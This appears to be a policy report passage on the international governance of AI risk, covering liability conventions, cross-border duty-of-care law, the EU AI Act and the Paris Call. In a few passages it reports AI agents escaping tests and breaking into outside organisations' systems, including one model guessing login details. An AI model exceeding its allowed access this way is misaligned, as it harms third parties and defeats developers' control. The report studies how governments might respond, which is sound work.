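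The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, in force since 2015, partly solves this problem for nuclear accidents. Each member country must have its own compensation system, and members jointly add to that compensation after a serious accident. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Half of the shared fund is reserved for victims outside that country, so domestic claims can't use up all the money.

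Each member of the convention must normally make at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $400 million, available from its own system. The size of the shared fund depends mainly on members' nuclear capacity, and with recent membership it would probably add a few hundred million dollars at most. Even a combined $800 million would cover less than 1% of a $100 billion loss. In the early 2020s the convention had 11 members, including the United States, Japan, India and Canada, but not China, France or Russia. Victims in non-member countries have no general right to the shared fund.

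The United States has also been slow to decide who pays. A 2007 law requires American suppliers of nuclear equipment to cover the country's contribution, but according to the Congressional Research Service, in February 2025 the government was still working on the formula for dividing the cost. The country still had a commercial reason to join. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) stresses that membership gives American exporters consistent liability rules abroad and also ensures compensation for victims. AI developers that sell worldwide might value similar protection, which would give their home governments a reason to negotiate.

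An AI fund could copy the nuclear fund's formula by charging each country according to the computing power its developers use. It would need far more money than that fund, and it would have to include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Its members would also have to agree on where an AI failure took place, because a model, unlike a reactor, may be trained in one country, run in a second and cause damage in thirty others.

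## Governing a risk that starts in one country and harms others

Compensation comes after an AI failure has done damage, and most countries that could be harmed have little power to prevent the failure. The governments of Kenya and Portugal, for example, cannot inspect a developer in California or Hangzhou. Governments that can inspect these developers would have to pay for prevention, while much of the benefit would go to other countries.

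### What prevention is worth to the country that pays

Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $6 billion a year and prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm, half of it abroad. The world would gain $4 billion a year, but the country would lose $1 billion, because it would avoid only $5 billion of harm at home. A government that considered only its own citizens' interests would therefore reject the measure.

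At that cost, the country would act alone only if more than 60% of the harm fell at home. In the Lloyd's payments scenario described earlier, the United States would bear the largest share of any country, but only about a third.

Other countries could pay the source country to act. If they paid it $3 billion, it would gain $2 billion overall, and together they would gain the same amount. But if 50 countries each stood to save $100 million, each would do best if the other 49 paid.

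An agreement could also lower the measure's cost, part of which may be business that developers lose to foreign rivals with laxer rules. If that part is $2 billion and the rivals' governments adopt the same measure, the cost falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, and the country gains from acting even without outside money. This matters most for the United States and China, where most leading developers have their headquarters, as ESRB notes.

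### One careless country

Now suppose that 20 countries each have a 0.1% chance a year of starting a disaster that harms all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one country starts one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%.

If one of the 20 is careless and has a 10% chance, the total rises to about 12%.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| All 20 countries at 0.1% | 2.0% |
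| One country at 10%, the other 19 at 0.1% | 11.7% |
| One country at 10%, the other 19 at zero | 10.0% |
| One country at 5%, the other 19 at 0.1% | 6.8% |

Even if the 19 careful countries eliminated their own risk, the total would barely fall, so a treaty that leaves out the careless country would achieve little. Halving the careless country's risk would help the other 19 almost three times as much as eliminating their own. It may therefore be in their interest to give that country money, training or security tools, even if they regard it as a rival.

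The number of countries such a treaty needs depends on the danger. Only a few countries could start a disaster by training a new frontier model, but far more could start one by misusing a model that anyone can download. An agreement between the United States and China would do less to prevent the second kind of disaster.

### What a harmed country can claim

International law recognises a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. The classic case is that of a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid $350,000 for the damage up to 1932, and the tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if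 there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The case is encouraging in that Canada answered for what a private company had done. But the International Court of Justice has since treated the duty as one of taking proper care. A country breaches it by neglecting precautions it should have taken, and harm alone does not prove a breach. If an AI developer secretly broke a sensible and well-enforced safety law, its government might therefore owe nothing to the victims abroad.

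Most of the cases concern pollution, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to harm done through software. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but this norm is voluntary and applies only when the state knows about the acts. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign bank in July, the American government could have said that even OpenAI did not know until a week after the attack ended.

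A harmed country might also find no court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent in advance. Canada and the United States took more than a decade to settle the smelter dispute, even though they were friendly neighbours and shared an interest in settling it.

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is much stricter. A country that launches a space object, or allows a launch from its territory, must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. This covers private launches too.

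Canada made the only formal claim under the 1972 Space Liability Convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978. The search for radioactive debris cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about 6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs, although there was no doubt about whose satellite it was.

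Under a similar convention for AI, the developer's home country in the first example would have to pay for all $10 billion of expected harm, so it would have good reason to spend $6 billion to prevent it. The same liability would make countries with large AI industries reluctant to sign, because they could owe trillions of dollars. The space convention also covers only death, injury and property damage, so a direct copy would probably leave out the income that businesses lose when a shared model stops working, which could be most of the loss.

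### Why an AI failure is harder to trace

Even with strict liability, the harmed country would have to show what caused the damage. The fumes in Washington State came from one smelter, and satellites have an identifiable owner, but several companies in different countries may have helped build an AI product.

Reed and colleagues divide this supply chain into the developer that trains a model, the deployers that adapt it, the user that operates it, and the recipient who is affected by the result. The user may never learn of a model's weaknesses because companies earlier in the chain either keep them confidential or never noticed them. Some faults arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's.

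Suppose an Indian company builds a payments agent on an American model, and a Brazilian bank's copy of the agent sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts. The fault appears only when the agent runs the model's latest update with a tool that the Indian company added. To prove that the American government failed in its duty of care, Brazil would have to show that American officials should have foreseen a problem that neither the model's developer nor the Indian company foresaw.

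The evidence would also be hard to get. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning need not be true, so Brazil's investigators would need the developer's internal records. No general rule gives a foreign government access to them. Even the American researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could examine only what OpenAI allowed.

### Finance, health and cybersecurity

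Finance has the best-organised international supervision, although the FSB's standards do not bind its members. Adrian and colleagues describe two ways to put pressure on countries that lag behind. The FSB reviews members' rules on cyber resilience, and the IMF considers cybersecurity when it assesses a country's financial sector. A bank that wants to operate abroad must also satisfy foreign supervisors. These methods work on banks and the officials who oversee them, but not on AI developers, which don't need a banking licence.

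International health rules are binding but weakly enforced. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO cannot punish a country that fails to report, and a country that reports promptly may suffer for it. South Africa announced the discovery of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. Much like the country in the first example, South Africa was harmed by giving a warning that mostly helped others.

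WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It aims to improve prevention and to give poorer countries a larger share of vaccines and medicines. Countries could not sign it until they had agreed an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. The WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to come into force, so the Pandemic Agreement is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028. It will not bind the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, unless a future government joins.

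Neither set of rules was written with AI in mind, and both deal mainly with outbreaks that have already begun. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Checks on DNA orders, which could stop an attack much earlier, vary from country to country. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025, and the US Congress was still debating the matter in 2026. A customer turned away by a careful supplier can try another in a country with no rules, so the 20-country example applies here almost exactly.

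In cybersecurity, national response teams exchange warnings about new flaws and attacks, often within hours. But no international body sets common standards for the whole economy or reviews whether countries meet them. The EU requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors find shared weaknesses. The ESRB cautions that the register may miss suppliers further down the chain, including the free software that many products depend on. The companies that build frontier models face even less outside control. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of those models as largely voluntary and led by the developers.

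### Europe's rules and the summer's attacks

The EU's AI Act is the main exception. Its rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model. A company that breaks the rules risks a large fine or even a ban, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

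According to the ESRB, the law applies to a developer anywhere in the world once its model is on the EU market or people in the EU use the model's output. An American company can avoid it only by giving up its European customers, which few would want to do. The EU can therefore influence how American companies behave without a treaty or the US government's consent.

The attacks of summer 2026 are the first test of these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor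 the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could start that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU organisations.

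The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the law extends that far. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test that accidentally escaped into the real world would count as one.

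If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model when it goes on sale but not in the months before, when its developer may be testing it with the safeguards turned down. That gap would affect more than two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model also entered three real companies' systems during a security test, after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

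The EU's resources and penalties are modest compared with the possible harm. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and the money would go to the EU's budget instead of the victims. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

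### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Governments issued several joint statements on AI risk in autumn 2026. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, and pursued its own initiative. In October, President Emmanuel Macron held talks with about 50 participants, including heads of government and leaders of major AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

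The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its text, published on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and beyond what any one state, company or international organisation can manage. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four non-profit organisations also signed, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the Call remains open to new signatories.

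Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised ways to shut down their models, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak.

That criticism is fair, although the Call is more useful than the list of governments suggests. It covers two of the most important developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which made promises that their own government did not. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and no authority could make it comply. An alert system without Google or any Chinese developer would also miss a large share of incidents.

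On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Most governments were absent from Paris, and the UN can bring in countries that have no leading AI developer but could suffer from another country's mistakes. But it cannot make the United States or China accept inspectors. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the persuading.

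### Who can use the best defences

Countries also have unequal access to the AI models that find software flaws. According to the ESRB, Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave mainly American institutions access to their most capable cyber models. They later gave access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing American export controls.

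The restrictions began with a US government order of 12 June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use a preview version. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

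The US Department of Commerce had lifted the restrictions on both models by 1 July, according to *Anthropic Brings Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The ESRB's July report describes the loss of access but not this reversal, so it gives too bleak a picture of the months that followed. Its broader warning still holds, because European institutions' future access still depends on decisions by an American company and the American government.

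The June order also resembled a failure that insurers fear, because it stopped a supplier's newest models for every customer at once, even though there was no technical fault or attack. A European bank that relied on Mythos 5 to check its software could have lost that protection overnight, while attackers using other models carried on. Insurers worried about accumulation risk therefore have to consider political decisions as well as outages.

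Poorer countries face a more lasting disadvantage. Besides the slower patching described earlier, Adrian and colleagues point to weaker supervision and less access to advanced defensive tools. However, custom-made systems give these countries some protection, because AI may be less effective at attacking such systems.

Sharing the models more widely would help defenders but also create more opportunities for theft or misuse. An American official could reasonably hesitate to give a foreign agency with poor security a model that can attack any major operating system. As a compromise, the developer could run the model itself and send each country a list of the flaws found in its code, with suggested repairs. The foreign agency would get much of the protection without controlling the model, but it would have to trust the developer with that code.

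### The case against global rules

Global rules would probably arrive too late for the models they were meant to control. Countries decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021 and adopted it 41 months later. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling about every four months, agents could complete tasks more than 1,000 times as long by the end of talks that lasted that long. Any technical limit in the first draft would probably be useless by then.

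Compliance would also be hard to check, which matters because a country that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but a model is a file that a developer can copy or hide. Large data centres are easier to find, although an inspector who sees the chips may not know what they are computing. Testing the models helps only as long as dangerous ones score differently from the rest. Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos Preview scored 100% on a standard hacking test, so the test could no longer measure how capable the newest models were.

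Global rules could also hold back defence. A ban on models that can find software flaws would take them away from banks and hospitals, while criminals would ignore it. The June export order briefly had this effect, even though it came from one government. A worldwide ban would be harder to reverse because many governments would have to agree.

These objections are much weaker against some rules than against others. Governments negotiated the core of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in less than a year in 1986 and 1987. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that left prevention to others would lose trade. But only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. AI developers have no safer product that does the same job, so a comparable limit on AI would cost them far more.

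### Steps that need less agreement

Cheaper measures avoid much of the incentive problem. Suppose a reporting system costs a country $200 million a year and averts $1 billion of expected harm, half of it abroad. The $500 million benefit at home is more than twice the cost, so the country has reason to act even if no other country does.

Incident reporting is the most promising of these measures. Governments adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. An AI equivalent could require a developer to tell its own government within 24 hours if an agent escaped from a test, and require that government to warn any country whose systems the agent might have reached. Hugging Face had to announce the July break-in without knowing who was responsible. A shared reporting channel could have prompted OpenAI to check its own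 agents sooner, though OpenAI could not have reported an escape it had not noticed.

Companies will hesitate to report failures if every report leads to a lawsuit. Civil aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from blame. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft have a right to take part. Similar rules for AI would let a harmed country obtain technical evidence without first proving its case in a foreign court. American developers would probably resist showing their records to foreign investigators, so the rules would need strong protection for trade secrets.

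Joint exercises are easier to arrange than measures that require new laws. Financial authorities from the G7 countries first rehearsed their response to a cross-border cyberattack in 2019. A version for AI could start with a faulty update to a widely used model. Officials would then have to work out whom to call, who could order the model's withdrawal, and how hospitals would work without it. National stress tests of banks would not cover most of these questions. An exercise cannot make countries cooperate in a real crisis, but it can reveal practical gaps, such as missing contact details.

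Countries could also recognise one another's tests of frontier models. If 30 countries each ran their own three-week test, one after another, approval would take 90 weeks, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. With mutual recognition, one good test could serve them all, including countries that cannot afford a testing institute. But developers could choose the most lenient tester, and every other country would then inherit its mistakes. Recognition would therefore have to depend on a common minimum standard, and each country would need the right to repeat a test whose result it doubted.
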